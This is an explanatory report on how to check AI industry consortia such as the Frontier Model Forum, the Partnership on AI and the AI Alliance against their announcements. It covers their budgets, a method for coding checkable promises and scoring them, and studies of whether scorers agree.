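# Measuring what AI industry consortia deliver against what they announce

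## What AI industry consortia are and who pays for them

An AI industry consortium is a standing organisation that competing AI companies, sometimes with universities, charities and public bodies, join and fund to work together. Older industries, from semiconductors to banking, have had such bodies for decades. The best known in AI include the Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, and the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance, both founded in 2023. Their founders announced that they would develop standards and shared tests of AI models, and fund research. It helps to know who belongs to each body, who governs it and how much money it has before checking those announcements against results, because a body with one employee cannot be expected to deliver as much as a body with thirty that makes the same promise.

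A consortium differs from a pledge, which companies sign without creating an organisation to carry it out. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a roundtable with President Trump. Its four points cover internal controls on models, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress reports on those controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball's account also gives no sign of a joint office, dues or staff. Anyone checking in two years whether the signatories kept their word will have to ask each of the six companies. A consortium provides more to check: a board with named members, a budget, publications and, in the United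 States, usually a yearly tax return.

### The three bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to *Progress Through Partnership*, the organisation's tenth-anniversary timeline. It is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, and companies are only one of several groups of members. When it announced its European steering committee, it said it had 140 "partners". The list in its *Annual Report 2025* includes all five founders (Facebook as Meta), OpenAI and Apple, but not Anthropic. It also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF, the Korea AI Safety Institute and many university centres.

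The Partnership's board had nineteen voting members at the end of 2024, according to Partnership on AI's tax return for that year, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). The annual report for 2025 lists Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair. Helen King of Google DeepMind and Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab joined the board that year. Partnership on AI reports that 53 percent of its 2025 revenue was corporate and 47 percent was philanthropic.

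The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and has a much narrower focus. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most capable general-purpose models. It is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations, and says that it is funded by fees from member firms and does not lobby. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum defines a "frontier" model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all those widely deployed for at least twelve months, so a model can qualify without being the best available.

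The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four have job titles in policy or public affairs. Each voting member can appoint one director, so the companies whose practices the Forum writes about control it. People from companies share the Partnership's board with others. The two boards overlap a little, because Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, appears on the Forum's list and in the Partnership's 2024 return.

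IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open-source AI, meaning models, data and tools that anyone may download and build on. It had more than 50 participants, but its organisers were still designing a governance structure, which might lead to a separate nonprofit (Weiss, 2023). The Alliance remained somewhere between a pledge and a consortium until June 2025, when it incorporated as two bodies, a research and education lab in the charity category and an association in the trade category for advocacy, industry standards and technology development (AI Alliance, 2025). By then it had more than 180 member organisations, and the association's page now gives a figure above 200, including Intel, AMD, Oracle, Dell and Sony.

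The Alliance announced a board of six for the lab and a board of four for the association, both to be co-chaired by IBM's Anthony Annunziata and a representative of Meta. The other seats on the lab's board went to BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons and ETH Zurich, and those on the association's board to Aitomatic and ServiceNow. A steering committee drawn from twenty member organisations oversees projects. In spring 2026, nearly a year after incorporation, AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" in place of a name for Meta, one of the two founding companies, on both boards and for ETH Zurich on the lab's.

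The lab's tax status is also less settled than the announcement suggested. The 2025 text called it a registered 501(c)(3), but at the end of November 2026 the footer of AI Alliance's *Blogs* page described the lab's application for recognition as pending with the US Internal Revenue Service. An organisation can operate while it waits, but donors cannot yet count on a tax deduction.

### What a charity and a trade association must disclose

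The numbers 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(6) refer to paragraphs of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) exists for charitable, educational or scientific purposes, and donors can normally deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(6) exists to promote the common business interests of its members, and gifts to it are not deductible as charitable donations. Members may treat their dues as a business expense, except for the share that pays for lobbying, as AI Alliance warns prospective members of its association. A trade association therefore fulfils its purpose by serving its members, though it may also benefit the public.

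Both kinds of body normally file Form 990, a yearly return that the public can inspect. Those that file the full form report their total revenue and expenses, the number of employees, the names of directors, and the pay of officers and the best-paid staff. They list grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations on a separate schedule. Donors' names go on another schedule, which the public copy normally leaves out, so the return seldom shows how much each company paid.

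A 501(c)(3) charity must divide each type of expense between programmes, management and fundraising, and give the cost of its three largest programmes, while a 501(c)(6) need only fill in the column of totals. The Forum, a 501(c)(6), left the columns for programme and management costs empty in its first return, a copy of which is on the data site Siviq. The only figures for how the Forum divides its spending are in its own annual report, where programmes take 55 percent in one year and 61 percent in the other.

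In its 2024 return, the Partnership put all of its programme spending, $6,385,283, under one heading, "general programs", so outsiders cannot work out what any one of its guidelines cost. The Partnership did not sign the return until November 2025.

Form 990 classes directors as "independent" based on their financial ties to the nonprofit itself, chiefly whether it pays them, not on their ties to the industry. The Partnership reported seventeen of its nineteen directors as independent. The Forum reported four out of five, and all four came from its member companies.

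### The budgets

The figures below come from the returns for 2024 and for the Forum's first year, from Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2020)*, and from the Forum's annual report. A dash means these documents give no figure.

| Consortium and year | Revenue | Expenses | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2020 | $7,720,140 | $8,483,592 | 38 |
| Partnership on AI, 2023 | $6,455,261 | $8,001,683 | – |
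| Partnership on AI, 2024 | $9,023,889 | $8,372,133 | 28 |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 to June 2024 | $2,001,096 | $1,026,420 | 1 |
| Frontier Model Forum, FY2025 | $3,000,000 | – | – |

The Partnership's income varies a good deal from year to year. It rose by 40 percent between 2023 and 2024, to $8.4 million, nearly all of which was contributions and grants. In 2020 and 2023 the Partnership spent more than it took in, and its net assets fell from $12.0 million at the end of 2020 to $7.2 million at the end of 2024. It had ten fewer employees in 2024 than in 2020. Salaries and benefits came to $5.8 million in 2024, or 69 percent of expenses. The Partnership made no grants that year; its staff's work is writing and bringing people together.

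The Forum's tax return labels July 2023 to June 2024 "FY 2023". Its annual report shows $2 million for "FY2024", which is almost certainly the same year and the same money. A time series that included both figures would count the $2 million twice.

In that first year the Forum spent about half of what it received. The table shows one employee because it counts staff for calendar 2023. The Forum hired its executive director in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. It spent $202,278 on legal fees, close to a fifth of all spending. It made no grants from this budget, which is separate from the money in the AI Safety Fund, a research fund it supports.

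The Forum does not publish its membership fee, but the totals fit a flat rate of $500,000 per company, which would bring in $2 million from four founding members and $3 million from six members. The first return also shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of the year. This rate is a guess from round numbers, and the real schedule may be more complicated. If it is roughly right, membership costs a frontier developer about as much as one or two senior engineers.

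There is no comparable figure for the AI Alliance. Public searches up to December 2026 turned up no Form 990 for either of its two bodies, an association and a charity named AI Alliance Community, Inc. The association's filings are harder to search for because it goes by several names. Its membership page uses both "AI Alliance Association" and "Open Source AI Association", while the privacy policy published in May (AI Alliance, 2026) uses "AI Alliance Innovation Association".

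On a help page, the AI Alliance lists annual dues for its association, from $1,250 for a company with fewer than 100 people to $75,000 for an "anchor" member, which joins by invitation. (The membership page has different tier names and no prices, so these sums may be out of date.) The association would need forty anchor members to match the Forum's $3 million. Joining the charity is free, but members are expected to contribute time, talent or assets to at least one working group or project. Much of the Alliance's resources may therefore be the working hours of its members' employees, which would not appear as revenue in any return. The Alliance's 2026 campaign page also gives a fundraising target of more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, which should be counted separately from money it already has.

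### From promise to effect

Budgets show only what goes into a consortium. Its results are best tracked in four stages: promise, output, adoption and effect. Suppose five makers of medical chatbots set up a consortium called the Dosage League. In January the League announces that by December it will publish a test of whether a chatbot gives safe advice about drug doses. This is a promise, a single statement about future work that someone can check on its own. The test the League posts on its website in November is an output. The following spring, a hospital chain that did not help write the test refuses to buy any chatbot that fails it. This is adoption, evidence that someone other than the producer uses the output.

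The League's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If dosing errors in the hospitals fall by a third, but the hospital chain was about to adopt a similar university test anyway, most of that fall would have happened without the League. Its effect is then close to zero, even though it kept its promise and people use its test. The League can also fail at an earlier step. It might publish the test on time but nobody runs it, or it might publish a different document from the one it announced.

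Counting outputs covers only one link. A count of twelve documents doesn't show whether the consortium promised twelve, thirty, or something else. It gives a two-page brief the same weight as a test that took a year to build, and a document no engineer opens the same weight as one that changed how companies release their models. A consortium can also raise its count by splitting one long report into four. Staff size distorts the count too, since a staff of 28 should publish more than a staff of two.

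The Partnership's anniversary timeline mixes claims about outputs, adoption and effects. An entry for 2021 reads "Four major resources published", which is a count of outputs. For 2022, the Partnership claims that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring the workers who label training data. An entry for 2019 comes closest to a claim of effect. In it, the Partnership says that conversations among members inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate body that works on showing where images and video come from. A reader can confirm the first claim by finding four documents, but confirming the second requires seeing what DeepMind changed. The third depends on whether the same companies would have founded the coalition without meeting at the Partnership, which a list of publications can't show.

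## Turning announcements into a list of checkable promises

A consortium's promises can be hard to track, even though the consortium publishes them itself. An announcement usually mixes firm plans with hopes and courtesies, often in the same sentence, and the web page may have changed a year later. Two people checking the same consortium can easily end up checking different promises.

Political scientists have worked on this problem with election manifestos. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if a researcher could use evidence to argue that the party had or had not done what the statement described. A promise to "ensure that our government shows respect for families" fails this test, however firm it sounds. A statement worded as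 "we support" or "we favor" counts if the party backs the action without reservation and the action is testable.

People still disagree about what counts as a pledge. Thomson and colleagues asked nine researchers to read part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Together they marked 99 pledges, but on average any two researchers had both marked only 74 percent of these. Agreement was higher in tests within single countries, from 80 percent in Ireland to 94 percent in Sweden.

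### The procedure

The same approach works for consortia with a few changes.

1. Collect the founding statement, launch posts, annual letters and every version of the "About" page. Founders often post the statement on their own sites too, and those versions can differ.
2. Save a dated copy of each. If a page has already changed, look for older copies in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine. The date of a copy shows when the text was online, which may be long after someone wrote it.
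3. Split the text into single promises, with one action and one result in each row.
4. For each row, record who is to act, what they are to do, any quantity, any deadline, the exact words, and the evidence that would settle whether they did it.
5. Grade how specific the promise is.
6. Have a second person repeat steps 3 to 5 without seeing the first person's list, then compare.

Scorers should write down what evidence would count as delivery before looking for it. Someone who promised a "library" and published a short brief will tend to argue that the brief was the library, and a sympathetic scorer may agree if nobody has set the test beforehand.

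Consortia often repeat themselves, so the list needs a rule for duplicates. Thomson and colleagues treat two pledges as similar if fulfilling one would at least partly fulfill the other. For example, one party may promise to cut a tax from 20 to 15 percent and another to cut it to 17.5 percent. Similar statements from one consortium can share a row that lists the date of each repetition. The row should keep the most specific wording.

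The list should label promises to carry on as before separately, because they are easier to keep. In a 2016 manuscript of the election study, which used a slightly smaller dataset, Thomson and colleagues' figures show that governing parties at least partly kept 89 percent of their pledges to leave something unchanged, compared with 56 percent of their pledges to change something. A consortium that promises to "continue convening experts" should get less credit than one that promises to build something.

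Deadlines are harder to set for consortia than for politicians, whose promises can be checked at the next election. Consortia write "in the coming weeks" or "over the coming months", and the scorer has to turn those phrases into dates using the same rule for every consortium. A generous rule would allow three months for "weeks" and twelve for "months" or "the coming year". Other limits would work too, as long as the scorer chooses them before looking at the results.

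A simple scale from 0 to 3 is enough to score specificity. A promise gets one point for a result that an outsider could observe, one for a quantity and one for a time limit, however loose. Without an observable result, it gets 0, even if it has a quantity and a time limit. "We will fund ten studies by June" gets 3, and "we will fund studies" gets 1.

### The Frontier Model Forum's founding statement

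The Forum's four founding companies announced it in a joint statement on 26 July 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* page and Anthropic (2023) have the same main text, but Anthropic's version opens with a four-bullet summary. Both the summary and the main text include a promise to set up an advisory board, but only the main text gives a time limit, "over the coming months", so that is the wording to record.

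Splitting the statement gives thirteen promises that an outsider could check:

| Who | Promise | Time given | Evidence that would settle it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Establish an advisory board | Coming months | Dated list of members | 2 |
| Forum | Develop and share a public library of evaluations and benchmarks | Coming year | Public page where anyone can get them | 2 |
| Forum | Establish secure information sharing among companies | Coming year | Signed agreement or working channel | 2 |
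| Forum | Establish secure information sharing with governments | Coming year | Confirmation from a government body that takes part | 2 |
| Forum | Identify the most important open questions in safety research | Coming year | Published list of questions | 2 |
| Forum | Identify best practices | Coming year | Document that names them | 2 |
| Founders | Consult civil society on the Forum's design | Coming weeks | Names of groups and dates of meetings | 2 |
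| Founders | Consult governments on the Forum's design | Coming weeks | Names of agencies and dates of meetings | 2 |
| Founders | Establish a charter | None | Text of the charter | 1 |
| Founders | Establish an executive board | None | Names of directors | 1 |
| Founders | Establish a working group | None | Names of members | 1 |
| Founders | Arrange funding | None | Accounts or tax return | 1 |
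| Forum | Support applications for problems such as climate change and cancer detection | None | Named project and what the Forum gave it | 1 |

None of the thirteen promises scores a 3, because the founders gave no quantities. A library of two benchmarks would satisfy the wording as well as a library of two hundred, so the scorer must decide how many benchmarks are enough to count as a library.

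The Forum's founders wrote a single sentence about sharing information "among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". Companies and governments need separate rows because information could be shared with one group and not the other. In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information, which is evidence for the companies row but not the governments row. "Relevant stakeholders" gets no row because nobody could list who they are.

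The library appears twice in the statement, first as a "public library of solutions" and later as a library of "technical evaluations and benchmarks". Publishing the evaluations would at least partly deliver the solutions, so the two share a row under the rule for duplicates. The founders promised only a "strong focus" on developing this library, which is weaker than promising to publish one. But they also described it as something to share, and it is possible to check whether a public library exists.

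Much of the statement is too vague to score. The founders said the Forum would "benefit the entire AI ecosystem", promote knowledge sharing and help the public understand the technology. Almost any publication would count as doing these things. They also said the Forum "welcomes the opportunity" to support work by the G7 and the OECD, and that it would "explore ways" to collaborate with the Partnership on AI and with MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. A single conversation would count as exploring ways to collaborate. These phrases belong in the saved text, with a grade of 0, so that a later reader can see what the scorer left out and disagree.

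The promise to coordinate research is a borderline case. The founders said the Forum would coordinate research in "areas such as" adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick), mechanistic interpretability (working out how models compute their answers) and four others. One scorer might accept a single joint project in one area, while another might want projects in all six. "Such as" supports the first reading, but then the promise would be very easy to keep. Scoring it 0 is safer than choosing a reading and presenting the result as a fact about the Forum.

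The promise to support beneficial applications is nearly as vague, but it still deserves a row. It would be hard to say how much support is enough, but much easier to see if there was none, because the Forum could not name a single project. Some vague promises can be tested only for this kind of complete failure.

### The advisory board that disappeared

The Frontier Model Forum repeated its promise of an advisory board for more than a year. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (25 October 2023), it again said the board was due "over the coming months". That December, its *Year in Review* (2023) listed the board as one of four initiatives for 2024, along with a call for research proposals, white papers and the admission of new members.

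The Frontier Model Forum's own list of releases, *Publications*, has entries for those three. The Forum started a first round of research grants in April 2024, published a brief on measuring the computing power used in training in May, and announced later that month that Amazon and Meta had joined. The list has no entry for an advisory board.

On a page copied on 20 May 2024, ten months after its founding statement, the Frontier Model Forum still said it would set up the board "over the coming months". A relative deadline on an undated page never passes, because each reader counts from the day they read it. The promise list should therefore count from the promise's first dated appearance, which puts the deadline at 26 July 2024 under the generous rule above.

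The Frontier Model Forum did not mention the advisory board in its progress update of 29 August 2024. But in a copy of its About page from 8 September, the Forum still wrote that its work "will also be informed by a global advisory board", with leaders from academia and civil society. In a copy from 9 September 2026, the Forum described its executive director and its operating board of company representatives in exactly the same words as in 2024, but it had removed the sentence about the advisory board that used to come next.

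The sentence could also be missing because the Forum had set up the board and moved the details elsewhere, so we need to look for an announcement before calling the promise dropped. None of the thirteen news items on the Forum's list, which runs from July 2023 to February 2026, announces a board. The Forum's December 2025 annual report names the six company directors but no advisers.

The founders described a group that would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. Two other groups could be mistaken for it, but neither has that job. When the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, it said a committee including outside experts would advise the fund's administrator. The Forum also meets regularly with outside specialists in biological safety, and these meetings feed into its briefs.

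On the public evidence, the advisory board is therefore a dropped promise. The Forum may have advisers it has never named, but in December 2023 it said it would announce them. A dated list of members would change this verdict. The deletion from the About page happened sometime in the two years between the two archived copies, and other archived copies could narrow down the date.

This mattered because the advisory board was the only part of the planned structure that would have given academics and civil society a standing role.

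### Objectives that change without notice

The Forum's founders listed four core objectives in July 2023. The fourth was to support applications that address large social problems, such as climate change, early cancer detection and fighting cyber threats. The Forum's October 2023 description of its mission still included this objective in general terms. Its September 2024 About page listed three aims: best practices, safety research and information sharing. The annual report for 2025 lists the same three as "core mandates".

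In a copy of its homepage from 22 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum again lists four "core objectives", but the fourth is now information sharing, so counting the objectives would not reveal the change. The old objective survives only in a line about keeping AI systems safe "so that they can meet society's most pressing needs", which gives a reason for safety work but doesn't commit the Forum to any application.

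In November 2024 the Forum published a brief to help security professionals use AI for cyber defence, and fighting cyber threats was one of the founders' three examples. A scorer could reasonably count this as partial support for the objective. No title on the Forum's publications list mentions climate or cancer. The Forum may have had good reasons to narrow its work, given its small staff, but it did not publish a statement withdrawing the objective alongside these changes.

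Sometimes a promise is reworded in a way that makes it easier to keep. In July 2023 the founders planned to consult civil society and governments on the "design" of the Forum, but on the page copied in May 2024, "design" had become "work". Consulting on design would give outsiders a say in how the Forum runs, whereas asking for comments on a draft could count as consulting on its work. The Forum reported in December 2023 that it had met "top voices from civil society and academia", and that some of its discussions with people across the field had covered best practices and governance frameworks. This supports the later wording better than the original. The promise list should keep the original and record the new wording as an amendment, so that a consortium can't improve its score by editing its website.

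The Forum has since made at least one promise that is much easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, online by late November 2026, sets out version 1.0 of a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and said it would put relevant ones into an updated version. Anyone can check whether the comment period stayed open until that date. The promise of an updated version gets a 1 because it has no deadline, and the word "relevant" lets the Forum reject any comment it likes. The Forum also said it would test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, but did not promise to publish the results.

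### How the Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance compare

The Partnership on AI began in 2016 with eight tenets, and most of them get a 0. Its founders said they would seek to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, listen to the public, and work to protect privacy and security. Several tenets are statements of belief, for example that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate. The clearest exception is a commitment to include representatives of the wider business community, which gets a 1 because a reader can check it against a membership list.

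Someone who coded only the tenets would conclude that the Partnership had promised almost nothing. The launch announcement, from September 2016, is more useful. In it the founders said the Partnership would publish research under an open licence and have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members. The licence promise gets a 1, and the board promise gets a 2 because "equal" is a quantity that anyone can check from a list of directors.

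The AI Alliance's six objectives, from December 2023, fall in between. IBM, Meta and the other participants said they would develop benchmarks and evaluation standards, create a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools, produce educational material and host events. Each of these gets a 1. They also planned to "foster a vibrant AI hardware accelerator ecosystem" by encouraging work on the software that AI chips need. There is no test for vibrancy, so this gets a 0, as do the general aims of advancing open models and supporting AI skills.

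In addition to its objectives, the Alliance promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee. It announced its boards eighteen months later, in June 2025. This can't count as late because the participants had not set a date.

The Forum's founding statement is the most specific of the three, mainly because eight of its thirteen checkable promises have some kind of time limit. The Alliance's objectives name products without dates, and the Partnership's tenets are mostly principles. None of the three texts sets a target number of evaluations, standards or grants.

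Specific promises make it easier to see when a consortium hasn't delivered. The Forum has a dropped promise on its list partly because its founders described an advisory board clearly enough for someone to notice its absence. If they had promised only to "engage stakeholders", no one could have shown that they dropped it. A promise list should therefore report the specificity grades next to the number of promises kept, so that it doesn't reward founders for being vague.

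### A body that has not started yet

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Researchers can start the list of its promises before it launches, instead of recovering old pages from archives.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed the talks on 13 September 2026. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money.

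Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

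*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of what the Authority might do. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, but had not yet approached some of them.

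As of late September, the working group had not decided who could join, whether the Authority would run tests itself, or how to divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already tests some models. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this will shut competitors out of writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

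None of this belongs in a promise list yet. The planned tasks come from anonymous sources, and Hassabis was making his own proposal. If the Authority launches without a scheme for certifying auditors, it will not have broken a promise. The reported plans should go in a separate table, which will show whether the founders scaled back their ambitions before making them public.

Other records are worth making now because they will be hard to reconstruct later. One is a record of each of the three companies' current practices: which outsiders test its models before release, which incidents it reports and how quickly, and who audits it. Without this record, nobody will be able to tell whether the Authority changed these practices or only wrote them down.

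Another is the existing work of the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong. The Forum published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025 and a brief on incident reporting in May 2026. If the Authority reissues this material as a standard, a scorer should credit it only for the precision it adds.

On launch day, someone should save the announcement from all three companies' sites and code it. The coding sheet can already include a blank row for each open question: who may join, who decides which models count as "frontier", who appoints the board, how much each member pays, when the first standard is due, and what happens to a member that does not meet it.

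The row on penalties may matter most. The companies modeled the planned Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The planned Authority would have no such government backing, and Stan reports that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Unless the founders write penalties into the membership terms, a company that fails a test could leave and carry on as before.

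## Scoring each promise and checking that scorers agree

Once the promise list is finished, someone has to score each promise and then check whether a second person would give it the same score. Choices in both steps can change a consortium's total by twenty points or more, even if what it did stays the same.

### Six verdicts

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The evidence set out in the row exists and met any deadline | The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to arrange funding, and its first tax return shows the money |
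| Kept late | The evidence exists but dates from after the deadline | Information sharing among companies was due by July 2024 under the generous rule, and the Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025 |
| Partly kept | Some of the promised result exists | The Forum promised to support work on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and published a brief on cyber defence |
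| Not kept | The deadline has passed and a search turned up nothing, or the consortium openly withdrew the promise | The invented Dosage League has no test on its website at the end of December |
| Dropped | The promise has vanished from later documents, with no delivery and no open withdrawal | The Forum's advisory board |
| Impossible to verify | The consortium could have delivered without leaving a public trace | A private channel to a government that no agency has confirmed |

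The hardest scores to tell apart are "not kept" and "impossible to verify". It helps to ask whether outsiders would have seen the result if it existed. If a consortium promised a public library of benchmarks and a careful search can't find one, the promise is not kept, because the public has to be able to find a public library. A promise to sign a confidential agreement may be impossible to verify, because a searcher would expect to find nothing whether or not the agreement existed.

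Some promises don't need a verdict yet. The Forum's promise to accept comments on its jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026 can't fail before that date, so it stays out of the count until then. A consortium can always say it is still working on an undated promise, so a scorer can set a long limit for these, say three years, and apply it to every consortium.

### How one team scored sixteen companies

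The most thorough published attempt to score AI promises covers individual companies, not consortia. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies that signed the eight commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

They first split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from the original text. The seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then wrote criteria for each indicator. To get the point for trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority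 to act.

The researchers used only evidence that the companies themselves had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected blog posts, research papers, model documentation and policies by hand, then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The two agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

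OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Apple came last with four, or 13 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

These scores are out of date because they describe what companies had published about the models of late 2024, all of which have since been overtaken. The rubric is still useful because Wang and colleagues published every verdict with its justification, so anyone can repeat the exercise or change a rule and see how the scores change.

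### Silence, vagueness, weights and dates

The White House scores depend heavily on how the researchers treated missing documents. They gave a company zero both when its documents fell short and when their search found none. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The 17 percent for model weight security is therefore the share of points for which companies had published proof. A company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that made prominent public commitments can fairly be judged on public disclosures, and that most could disclose more without weakening their security.

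Vague promises, by contrast, raise scores, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Scorers can read the same promise very differently, as they did with bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. In a 2024 Transformer news article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the wording was so loose that a bounty could exclude many problems with models and still comply. He still counted OpenAI as having failed, because its programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both of the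 points available for bounties. OpenAI may have changed its programme in the second half of 2024, or the two assessments may have used different standards. A consortium's result can include the specificity grades, as in "kept six of eight promises graded 2, and all five graded 1".

Promises that do not apply are a related problem. The sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored averaged 92 percent on marking AI-made audio and images, the best result for any commitment. Half of those companies did not make audio or image models, but Wang and colleagues gave them the points anyway. Consortia also make conditional promises, such as updating a guideline if the law changes. If the law has not changed, scorers should leave the promise out of the total instead of counting it as a success.

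Scores also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Counting all 30 equally gives public reporting, which has seven, more than three times the influence of bug bounties, which have two. Google then scores 77 percent and Microsoft 73. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, Microsoft leads by 74 to 72, and the average for all sixteen companies falls from 53 percent to 49. Neither method is wrong, but a consortium's promises differ even more in size, from setting up a working group to building a library of tests, and any weights would be one scorer's opinion of what matters. The safest course is to count each promise once, show the full table, and let readers apply their own weights.

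The cut-off date matters most for recent signatories. By the end of 2024, Apple had had five months to act on its commitments, and the others at least fifteen. A fair comparison between consortia would score each one at the same age, for example two years after its founding statement, as well as on a common date. The scorer should exclude evidence published after the chosen day. Otherwise, a consortium that publishes a missing document after seeing a draft of its score will look better than one that saw no draft.

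### Why the average is 52, 53 or 54 percent

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang and colleagues gives different averages for the sixteen companies in different versions. The abstract gives 52 percent on the journal page and in the conference listing, 53 percent in a version from September 2025, and 54 percent in the published proceedings, although the main text of the proceedings version gives 53.3 percent.

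Five verdicts account for most of this discrepancy. The September version includes two tables of scores, one apparently left over from an earlier draft. The older table adds up to 251 out of 480 points, or 52.3 percent, and the newer one to 256, or 53.3 percent. Palantir received three of the five extra points, for model weight security, and Scale AI and Salesforce received one each for information sharing. Neither table produces 54 percent, which would take at least 257 points, so that figure is probably a mistake or comes from another draft.

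Palantir's three points also raise the average for model weight security from 17 percent to 23. The results section has the new figure, but the abstract still has 17. The points are doubtful because, according to the text, no company got full marks in this area and only Anthropic reported a programme against insider threats, while the newer table credits Palantir with both. Without those points the overall average would be 52.7 percent, so 53 is the best figure to quote whether or not they are valid.

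The differences are small, and readers can trace them only because the researchers published their individual verdicts. Anyone scoring a consortium should do the same, number each version of the score sheet, and list what changed.

### What a company's score can show about a consortium

At the end of 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had six members, and they took the top six places in the White House ranking. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. This gap alone doesn't show that the Forum works.

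But the same six companies were also among the first seven to sign, and they include some of the largest and best-funded AI developers. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, was outside the Forum and scored 37 percent, but one company is too few for a useful comparison. The rubric itself also accounts for 3 points of the 34-point gap, because one indicator covers membership in a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely on the basis of Forum membership. The rest of the gap could come from the Forum, from the companies' size, or from habits they had before they joined.

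Company scores can also mislead by crediting a consortium with its members' separate work. In the eighth White House commitment, companies promised to support AI systems for the three problems the Forum's founders had named: climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each got the point for their own work. That work counts towards the Forum's promise only if the Forum contributed to it.

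Three other scoring designs handle the relationship between a group and its members differently.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether governments do what they agree to at summits of the G7, a club of rich democracies. It has published a report every year since 1996, according to the *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (Global Governance Program, 2020), which the program revised in May 2026. The group counts only a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" as a commitment (Juricevic, *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, 2000). Each member then gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress or −1 for non-compliance. Analysts use the same scale for the larger G20 group, but score only a selection of priority commitments (*Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments*).

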